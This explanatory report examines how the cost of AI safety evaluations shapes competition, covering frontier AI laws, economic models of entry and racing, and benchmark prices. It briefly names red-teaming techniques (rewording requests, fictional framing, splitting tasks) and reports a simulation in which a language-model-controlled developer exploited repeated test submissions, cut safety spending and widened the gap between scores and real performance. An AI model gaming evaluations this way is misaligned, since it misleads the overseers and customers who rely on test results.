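# How the cost of safety evaluation shapes competition among AI developers

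## What AI safety evaluation is, who must do it, and why its cost matters for competition

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Testers may check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into computer systems without human guidance. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies began testing voluntarily, but since 2025, laws in the European Union and several US states have made parts of the practice mandatory, while the tests have grown longer and more expensive.

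A company with billions of dollars in sales can bear the cost of safety evaluation more easily than a company with few customers. Critics of testing rules therefore expect them to protect the largest developers from smaller rivals, while supporters expect them to make models safer across the industry. How right each side is depends partly on what the tests involve and who is legally required to run them.

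### What testers do

The simplest kind of evaluation is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or short tasks with known answers. A program gives each question to the model and scores the reply. A benchmark might contain questions about laboratory methods in virology, or harmful requests that the model should refuse. Writing the questions takes expert time, but repeating the test on another model costs little more than the computing. A high score on a knowledge benchmark shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that anyone could act on it.

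In an agent task, testers give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps, such as finding a flaw in a server and using it to break in. The testers need a sealed-off computing environment, and a single run can last hours. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones, or on the twentieth attempt. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, has no natural stopping point, which is one reason the cost of a thorough evaluation is hard to determine.

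In expert misuse testing, usually called red teaming, specialists in biology, chemistry or computer security try to get past the model's safeguards. They reword requests, hide them in fiction, or split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces. Few people have the skills to do this, and the developer may need these specialists again each time it changes the safeguards.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps novices. Researchers recruit people without specialist training and randomly assign them to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, such as a safe laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one, and the difference in their results is the uplift. This method comes closest to answering the question policymakers care about, but it requires participants, supervision and often weeks of work. The developer may have a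 newer model by the time the study ends.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most safety evaluation themselves. They hold the unreleased model, the versions without safeguards and the training records. They also have a stake in the results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's objection that companies should not "grade their own homework". Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, but they rely on developers for access.

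Governments also have testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. According to CSIS, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before that power was due to begin. When a public body runs a test, taxpayers cover much of what the developer would otherwise pay.

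### What the law requires in December 2026

Three US states have frontier AI laws, and all three use the same compute and revenue thresholds to decide who is covered. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A "large frontier developer" is a company above the compute threshold that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory controlled by a large company still meets the revenue threshold.

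California's SB 53 came first, taking effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, 2025). It puts light duties on every developer above the compute threshold. They must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date and intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

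Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do about the results and how they use outside assessors. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved.

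New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, legislators used the 2026 amendment to adopt the $500 million revenue threshold, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and delay enforcement until January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay a share of its running costs.

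Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the filing and whistleblower duties begin when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow on January 1, 2028. From then on, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

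Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, or if the AI Office designates it. According to CSIS, a provider of such a model has extra duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The test for systemic risk applies to the model and has no revenue floor, so a start-up with hardly any sales can owe the same duties as Google.

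An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. But the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, as the National Law Review noted. Those duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

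Enforcement has so far consisted of asking providers for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was also pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.

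| Law | Who owes the full duties | Dates | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 | Optional, but the developer must disclose it |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Enforcement from January 2027 | Optional, but the developer must disclose it |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Yearly independent audit |
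| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Providers of models at or above 10^25 operations, or that the AI Office designates | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | The Act allows internal evaluation; a voluntary code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions |

Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026, and about fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are uncertain and probably too low, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Even so, the European rules cover many more models than the American laws do.

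### Publishing, testing, auditing and approval

Commentators often describe all of these laws as "mandatory testing", which blurs duties with very different price tags.

California and New York require large developers to publish a testing plan and penalize them for breaking it, but neither law explicitly mandates specific tests, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A developer therefore largely determines its own testing costs, since it can promise a few benchmarks instead of paying for a dozen uplift studies. The penalties are also modest, as $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as large. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the approach as a way to gather evidence while the science is immature. Companies design their own safety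 practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims.

The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, whether or not they have promised to, so providers must pay for computing, staff and expertise for each such model. The Act does not specify how much testing is required, and it allows providers to do it internally. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that fills in the details, calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find qualified experts. Uuk summarises an open letter objecting that the most demanding European duties still rest on companies' own declarations.

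The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit "of compliance". The auditor reads the developer's unredacted documents, examines its internal controls and reports whether it has substantially done what the law and its own framework require. Although CSIS discusses this under the heading of third-party evaluations, the audit does not require new tests of the model. The developer pays the auditor's fee and for the staff time to answer questions once a year, however many models it releases. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Before the law passed, the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected that no infrastructure for credible audits of this kind exists anywhere. If that is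 still true in 2028, the few qualified auditors will be able to charge high fees, and the largest developers may hire them first.

Premarket approval, the usual rule for new drugs and aircraft designs, is the heaviest of these burdens. A company must produce evidence that satisfies a regulator, and it earns nothing from the product while it waits. None of the four laws requires premarket approval. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois act to securities regulation, under which companies must disclose information and the public judges it. The European Commission can order a provider to correct a problem, but the provider does not need the Commission's consent to release a model. US federal controls on the release of certain models, which began in June 2026, come closer to approval in practice.

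### Fixed, sunk and compliance costs

Suppose a rule requires every developer to run tests that cost $2 million a year. An incumbent, a firm already established in the market, has sales of $1 billion. An entrant, a firm trying to get into the market, has sales of $20 million.

The $2 million is a fixed cost because it does not grow with the amount a firm sells. It equals 0.2 percent of the incumbent's sales and 10 percent of the entrant's. If the entrant spends the money and then fails, it can resell the servers it bought for $500,000, but it cannot recover the $1.5 million it paid to experts and test designers. That $1.5 million is a sunk cost, which an investor must risk before knowing whether the product will sell.

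Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule beyond what it would have spent anyway. If the rule requires $2 million of testing and the entrant had already planned to spend $800,000, its compliance cost is $1.2 million. If the incumbent already ran all of the tests, its compliance cost is zero. The incumbent's case is plausible, since the California legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires what the biggest companies already do may cost them very little, so their support for it is weaker evidence of their willingness to bear burdens than it might seem.

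Evaluation is only roughly a fixed cost. It rises with the number of models a company releases and with what those models can do, though not with sales. A small developer that releases one model a year may spend less on evaluation than a large one that releases ten, but far more per dollar of revenue.

### Two claims about the cost

The entrenchment claim is that costly evaluation protects incumbents because they can spread the expense over more sales, already employ the specialists, and face fewer challengers once the cost of entry rises. If this is right, testing rules should be followed by fewer new developers, more small firms being sold to large ones, or companies deliberately staying below a testing threshold. The safety claim is that required evaluation makes models safer across the industry because companies that would have skimped on testing have to look for dangers and deal with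 them. Evidence for this would be hazards that developers found and fixed before release and fewer serious incidents afterwards, especially at firms that previously tested little, and not just more published reports.

Both claims can be true of the same rule. A testing requirement might drive two of six developers out of the market and make the other four more careful. Both can also be false, if the tests are cheap and catch nothing.

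Exempting small firms only partly eases the conflict. It lowers the barrier to entry but leaves those firms' models outside the rules, and a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue. California's legislature accepted this tradeoff to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In its findings, it acknowledged that such companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state might then need another law.

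## What economic models say about testing costs and market structure

A testing bill equal to 10 percent of a small firm's sales clearly burdens that firm, but it doesn't by itself determine how many firms will remain in the market. Some firms will leave, others will never enter, and the survivors will pick up customers. Economists study these adjustments with models of free entry, in which firms keep joining a market as long as a newcomer could cover its costs.

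### How many firms a market can support

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product. The price P falls as their total output Q rises, so that P = a − bQ, where a is the price at which nobody buys and b is the drop in price for each extra unit sold. Each firm pays c to supply each unit, plus a fixed cost F every year to be in the market. For an AI developer, F would include the cost of training and testing.

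A firm that sells one more unit gains the margin on it, P − c, but pushes down the price of the q units it already sells by b each. It stops expanding when the two balance, at P − c = bq. With n identical firms, Q equals nq, and substituting that into the price equation gives

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1)).

Each firm therefore earns (P − c)q, or (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²), before it pays F. Firms enter until one more would make a loss. Setting these earnings equal to F and solving for n gives

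n = (a − c) / √(bF) − 1,

rounded down to a whole firm. This is the textbook Cournot model of competition with free entry added. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives the earnings formula for the more general case of products that are only partial substitutes.

The quantity (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market in dollars. A monopolist would earn a quarter of that amount before fixed costs. In this example, a law requires every firm to run a test that costs $1 million a year.

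| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Market size, (a − c)²/b | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Yearly fixed cost per firm before the test | $390 million | $1 million |
| Firms before the test | 4 | 9 |
| Firms after the test | 4 | 6 |
| Change in the margin on each unit sold | None | Up 43 percent |

In the large market, each of the four firms earns $400 million before fixed costs and $10 million after them. A fifth firm would cut everyone's earnings before fixed costs to $278 million, so none enters. The test reduces each firm's profit by $1 million and changes nothing else. Prices stay the same because a fixed cost doesn't affect whether the next sale is worth making. In the small market, each of the nine firms earns exactly the $1 million it needs to cover its fixed costs. The test doubles those costs, and three firms have to leave before the remaining six earn enough, at $2.04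 million each.

Rounding makes the large market look slightly less likely to lose a firm than it is. Each firm had $10 million to spare, so an $11 million testing programme would leave room for only three firms. Across many markets of this size, with fixed costs varying around $390 million, a $1 million test would remove a firm from about one market in 150.

The result depends on the cost of the test relative to what a firm must spend anyway. Because F is under a square root, fixed costs have to quadruple to halve n + 1. A compute threshold therefore acts partly as a small-firm exemption, because any company that has paid for 10^25 operations of training already has a large F, and the test increases it by only a small proportion. The small market in the table looks more like one for cheap specialised models, which the frontier laws don't cover. The share of firms that leave is roughly the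 same when products are less similar. If a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price only half as much as the firm's own extra unit does, the small market has 17 firms before the test and 11 after it.

Losing three firms costs society roughly $3.5 million a year. Buyers in the small market lose about $3.8 million to higher prices, and the surviving firms gain about $0.2 million. The net loss is smaller than the $6 million that the six survivors spend on tests, because the three departed firms no longer duplicate the others' fixed costs. A rule that prevented more than $3.5 million of harm a year would be worth having even though it left fewer firms in the market. This calculation leaves out innovation, however, and a new firm's main contribution may be a product that the others would never have built.

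### Costs that fall harder on rivals

The firms in that example all pay the same for the test. In practice the leader often pays less, and it may then welcome a rule that costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained why making production more expensive for rivals can be a better strategy than selling below cost. A large firm that sells below cost loses more than its smaller rival does, and may never earn the money back. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, it gains at once because they cut output and the market price rises, even if none of them closes. Salop and Scheffman's examples include a mandatory product standard, which can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the leader, and an industry-wide wage agreement in US mining, which hurt small, labour-intensive producers more than large mechanised ones.

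Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The strategy pays if the market price rises by more than the leader's own average cost, which works out as

(rise in the fringe's marginal cost) / (rise in the leader's average cost) > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εs).

Here σ is the leader's market share, ε is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1 percent, and εs is the percentage rise in the fringe's output after the same price increase. If the leader has 60 percent of the market, ε is 1 and εs is 2, the right-hand side is 2.25. A rule that adds $1 to the leader's cost per unit is then profitable for the leader if it adds more than $2.25 to its rivals' costs per unit. If the leader already does everything the rule requires, its own cost does not rise, and any increase in its rivals' costs makes the rule profitable for it.

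A safety test doesn't fit this model well. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. A one-off test doesn't change the cost of serving the next customer, so rivals who stay in the market have no reason to sell less. The leader benefits only if the test drives a rival out or keeps one from entering.

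If one of the nine firms in the small market can satisfy the new rule with work it has already done and paid for, three of the other eight leave, and that firm's yearly profit rises from zero to $1.04 million. In the large market no firm leaves, and the same advantage earns the firm nothing extra. An established developer would therefore gain most from a testing rule where testing is expensive compared with the other costs of entry. Tests that must be repeated for every release are an intermediate case, since a small rival may release fewer models instead of closing, which still helps the established developer.

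None of this shows that a given leader supported a rule to hurt its rivals. Salop and Scheffman also considered cost increases that make the product more attractive, which can leave buyers better off even though they pay more.

### Costs that firms escalate themselves

So far, F has been set by technology or law. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms choose some of the most important sunk costs themselves. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size and gains little by spending more. A soft-drink company can always advertise more heavily, and if it does, its rivals must follow or lose customers. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. He found that larger markets could hold many more firms when products were plain and firms advertised little, but that a few firms still dominated even very large markets when firms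 competed through advertising.

Under the free-entry formula, if the large market grew from $10 billion to $40 billion and fixed costs stayed at $390 million, it would support nine firms instead of four. But if the larger market led each firm to quadruple its fixed spending to compete, it would still support only four.

Spending on training escalates in the same way as spending on advertising. A developer that spends more gets a better model and takes customers from all its rivals, so they spend more too. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A $1 million test would add less than 1 percent to that. If Sutton's mechanism is at work, the market for frontier models would be concentrated even without testing rules, and an observer who saw few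 firms and expensive tests could easily blame testing costs for concentration caused by training costs.

Spending on testing could also escalate, because elicitation has no natural stopping point and a developer can always pay for more. A law that names a fixed set of tests limits the required spending, but one that requires every developer to match the best current practice would let the richest company set everyone's costs. Salop and Scheffman described a similar pattern in advertising, where the most efficient advertiser raises its spending and less efficient rivals have to match the effect.

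### When a test helps the firm nobody knows

In all of these models, testing is purely an expense. Hayne Leland's 1979 article *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* describes the opposite case, in which a minimum quality standard rescues a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad.

Suppose customers would pay $100 a month for a safe model and $40 for an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart and believe half are safe. They will offer $70. If a safe model costs $80 per customer to provide, careful developers lose money and leave the market, and only the $40 product is left. A credible test that costs $5 per customer brings the careful developers back, because they can charge $100.

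The test is worth most to an entrant without a reputation, because it raises the price the entrant can get from $70 to $100. A famous developer may already get $95 because of its name, so the test barely pays for itself. Where buyers care about safety but cannot observe it, required testing can therefore narrow an incumbent's advantage.

The premise is realistic for many AI products. Qian and colleagues mention DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" that fell short of its promises, and argue that sellers can compete less hard when customers struggle to judge quality. But their results also give entrants a reason for caution. In their economic model, one company supplies the underlying AI model to two smaller firms that build products on it. Policies that increase competition over quality always benefit consumers in this setting, but they reduce the two smaller firms' profits and raise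 the supplier's.

Some careful firms would pay for a useful test even if no law required it. But a firm can run a test and withhold a result it dislikes, and buyers cannot easily compare tests that each seller has designed for itself.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) gives another reason to require testing. In its model, a firm may run up to two experiments on a product before submitting it to a regulator, who can keep it off the market. The firm pays for each experiment, and the results are public. The firm earns more from a better product but would be willing to sell a mediocre one. The regulator insists on a slightly higher standard, so the firm has to gather evidence it would otherwise have skipped.

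A simplified version of the model, in which the regulator and the firm share the same opinion of the product, shows how approval works. They have seen four successes in ten trials, so they expect quality of 0.40, and the regulator requires 0.41. If the next experiment succeeds, the record becomes five out of eleven, or 0.45, and the product passes. If it fails, the record becomes four out of eleven, or 0.36, and the firm must try again or withdraw. Customers therefore know more about the products that reach the market. Carpenter and colleagues found that people buy more of these products and switch more readily to better ones, even if approval hardly improves average quality. That willingness to switch would help an entrant, although this is an inference, since the model contains only one firm on the regulated side. Carpenter and colleagues also left out some of the costs of approval and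 said that their model was not by itself a case for creating a new regulator.

Two features of AI regulation weaken this mechanism. The firm experiments because the regulator can refuse approval, and none of the four main frontier AI laws gives a regulator that power. More seriously, the laws mostly address catastrophes, whose victims would seldom be the developer's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little incentive to prevent them. A business choosing a model to answer customer emails will pay for evidence that the model answers accurately, but it has much less reason to pay extra for proof that the model cannot help a stranger make a pathogen.

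The demand effect would also have to be large to offset the cost. The gap between the most any buyer would pay and the unit cost (a − c) would have to grow by 41 percent to keep all nine firms in the small market after the test. In the large market, where no firm leaves because of the test, a 19 percent rise would be enough to support a fifth firm.

Leland also argued that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, because its members gain from keeping others out.

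### How the number of rivals affects safety

If testing costs do reduce the number of developers, the effect on safety depends on whether competition makes firms more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model in which competition makes them less careful. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A parameter e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

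When none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs the same two effects of cutting safety slightly. The cut raises the team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, but it also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. With more teams, the second effect shrinks because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI fails. The teams settle on a safety level of s = μ/(en), or on full safety if this exceeds 1. If μ and e both equal 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

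Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than skimping on safety does. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a disaster probability of 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the fewest risks when they don't know one another's capabilities. With two teams, at μ = 1 and e = 1, revealing both teams' capabilities raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent. This complicates evaluation rules, because rivals can learn something about who is ahead from published dangerous-capability tests.

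A safety requirement that binds everyone works well in the model. If a law forced all teams up to s = 0.9, each would give up the same amount of speed, the order of finish would not change, and the risk would be 10 percent however many teams took part. The International AI Safety Report says that real companies risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for extra testing. A common rule removes that penalty if it covers all the competitors.

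Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about such rules because labs in his model can respond by speeding up. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each considers only its own share of the danger it adds, and finishing earlier improves its odds of winning the market. With two labs, each devotes 11 percent of its computing power to capability research. That share rises to 50 percent with three labs and 95 percent with four, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. Gan assumed the 75 percent risk for three labs in this scenario, so the direction is more informative than the exact numbers.

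Even the direction of the effect depends partly on the model's assumptions. Gan's main version holds the industry's total danger constant at a given speed, so each lab's share of it shrinks as more labs join. If every lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, which range from one lab to five. When he raised the share of computing that every lab must devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk with three labs fell from 75 to 54 percent. The labs also raised their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which kept the risk from falling further.

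In models like these, a testing cost that drove out a developer could reduce risk, so entrenching the remaining firms would be one way the rule made the world safer. That is a weak basis for policy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that even with only two firms, racing at full speed is still an equilibrium when the hazard is low enough. The distance between competitors may matter as much as their number. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe moves brought faster progress but a higher chance of a setback for the winner, and falling behind pushed players towards unsafe moves. A rule that slowed small developers without removing them might also push them towards unsafe development.

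Tsoy's model seems at first to suggest the opposite. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several downstream firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots for their customers. Accidents like toxic replies or bad legal advice cost the downstream firm money through fines or lost reputation. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer. Tsoy found that competing firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they acted together to maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others.

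Competing firms invest more in safety than they would in a cartel, but adding firms does not necessarily make products safer. Take Tsoy's formulas with products that are half substitutable and accident costs that halve whenever safety data doubles. Two competing firms each invest 15 percent more in safety than they would in a cartel, and five firms each invest 53 percent more. But each of the five still invests about 17 percent less than each of the two, because it has fewer sales over which to recover the expense. The provider, by contrast, invests more as the number of downstream firms grows, since one improvement serves all of them, though it tends to invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit.

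Tsoy's model and the race models differ mainly in how they assume safety affects a firm's chances. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety slows a team down in a race with a single winner, whereas in Tsoy's it lowers costs in a market that many firms share. Tsoy's downstream firms also pay for their own accidents, while a disaster in a race model harms everyone, and each competitor ignores most of the damage it might do to the others. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, and his assumptions seem more realistic for harms such as bad advice from chatbots. The race models are a better fit for the weapons and loss-of-control risks that frontier laws address, although their single finish line is hard to reconcile with a market in which companies overtake one another every few months.

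In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never lowers total safety investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the downstream firms. He contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, in which a weak rule could backfire. A very strict rule in Tsoy's model can still make the provider leave the market or lead firms not to use AI at all. Fines for accidents also raise safety investment, so liability might substitute for required tests. Subsidies raise it without cutting profits, but they need public money. Tsoy also sketches an extension with several competing providers, in which their fees fall while safety investment stays the same.

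### A simulation of evaluators that charge for tests

Formulas like these become unmanageable once evaluators, investors and regulators all react to one another. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead simulated such a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. The developers, investors and regulator followed simple rules in some runs and were controlled by language models in others.

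One experiment made the evaluator a business that earns money from the developers it scores. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and have only the best score count, and paying customers got early information about new tests. Two of the six developers had rich parent companies that gave them a large extra allowance for submissions, and two had none. The set-up resembles a real case that Dave and colleagues mention, in which Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

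Dave and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.17 for six equal firms and 0.20 for five. The index rose by an average of 0.041 over 30 rule-based runs, a change that chance would produce about one time in five. It fell by 0.029 in the two runs with language models. Neither result is strong enough to count as a finding. The experiment also could not have shown whether paid evaluation keeps new firms out, because no developer could enter or leave the simulated market.

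In the two language-model runs, the developer that gained the most market share, about 8 percentage points, reduced the share of its budget spent on safety, and the gap between published scores and what customers experienced widened slightly. Dave and colleagues attribute the gain to that developer's ability to make use of the extra submissions. Researchers could look for the same pattern in real data. If it holds there, paid evaluation would favour developers that can exploit repeated attempts, whether or not their models are safer.

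## What AI safety evaluations cost in money, staff and time

The earlier worked examples assumed tests costing $1 million or $2 million a year. Published prices for a single evaluation range from less than a dollar to $1.9 million, depending mostly on whether the evaluation needs people or only computers.

Most of these prices are for capability benchmarks, which measure how well a model writes code, browses the web or reproduces research. The prices are a fair guide to the cost of safety tests built the same way, such as agent tasks in computer security, but a poor guide to the cost of red teaming or uplift studies.

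### Computing

AI companies charge outside users by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost several times as much as input tokens, which it reads. Agent tasks use a lot of both, since the model rereads the growing record of its work at each step.

The most detailed public accounts of evaluation costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic project led from Princeton. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 per run and $16 per million tokens. The project left out cybersecurity benchmarks, the closest to a safety test, because they were hard to integrate.

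The average hides a huge spread, as the prices collected in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) show.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent handling airline customer service | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent fixing 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent answering research questions with tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
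| MLE-Bench | One agent entering 75 machine-learning contests | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Much of the variation in evaluation costs comes from the price of the model. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, also affects the cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $1,577 to run and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 percent.

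Grading can be a large expense. The PaperBench figure is for OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and includes about $8,000 for the agent's work and $1,320 for a cheaper model to grade it. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the agent's work.

### Repeated runs

Most of these prices cover only one attempt at each task, and an agent's results can vary between attempts. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed consistently across eight runs.

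If a model has an even chance of solving each task in a 50-task benchmark, one pass gives a score with a standard error of 7 percentage points. Eight passes reduce the error to 2.5 points but cost eight times as much.

Repetition matters even more for a dangerous ability that appears only occasionally. If a model succeeds in breaking into a server on one attempt in ten, the chance of detecting this ability is 10 percent with a single run and 57 percent with eight.

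Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times would raise the cost of HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. The $320,000 and $75,000 figures are projections, not reported spending.

### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Evaluators can avoid much of this expense on static question sets. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests that Stanford released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Later researchers found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions and estimated models' scores on the full exam with an error of about 2 percent.

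Sets with thousands of questions can be cut this deeply because most of the questions add little information. If a fraction p of models answer a question correctly, the information it gives about their relative ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half of them succeed and about 0.01 when 99 percent do, so the easier question gives about a twenty-fifth as much information.

Agent benchmarks often have only 50 to 300 tasks, and each task is a long, noisy and expensive run. Results also change with the scaffold, so a subset of tasks that gives accurate results with one scaffold may give misleading results with another. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and typically saved about $450 per agent across six benchmarks.

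The shortened tests ranked the agents in roughly the right order but were much worse at predicting their full scores. Ndzomga therefore advises against using them to make claims about absolute capability. This makes them unsuitable for much of safety evaluation, which is meant to establish whether a model can do something dangerous at all, not how it ranks against other models. The method also drops the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would probably show up first.

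### How much computing to give the model

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop a run, and this choice can greatly change the result. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures a model's cyber ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. For frontier models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

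A low limit fails the model on the longest tasks first, because these need the most tokens. AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed to solve it. The relation is a power law,

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k,

with k between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. As rough magnitudes, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those magnitudes climb faster than the fitted exponents imply, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend, so the formula is better for planning a budget than for predicting a bill.

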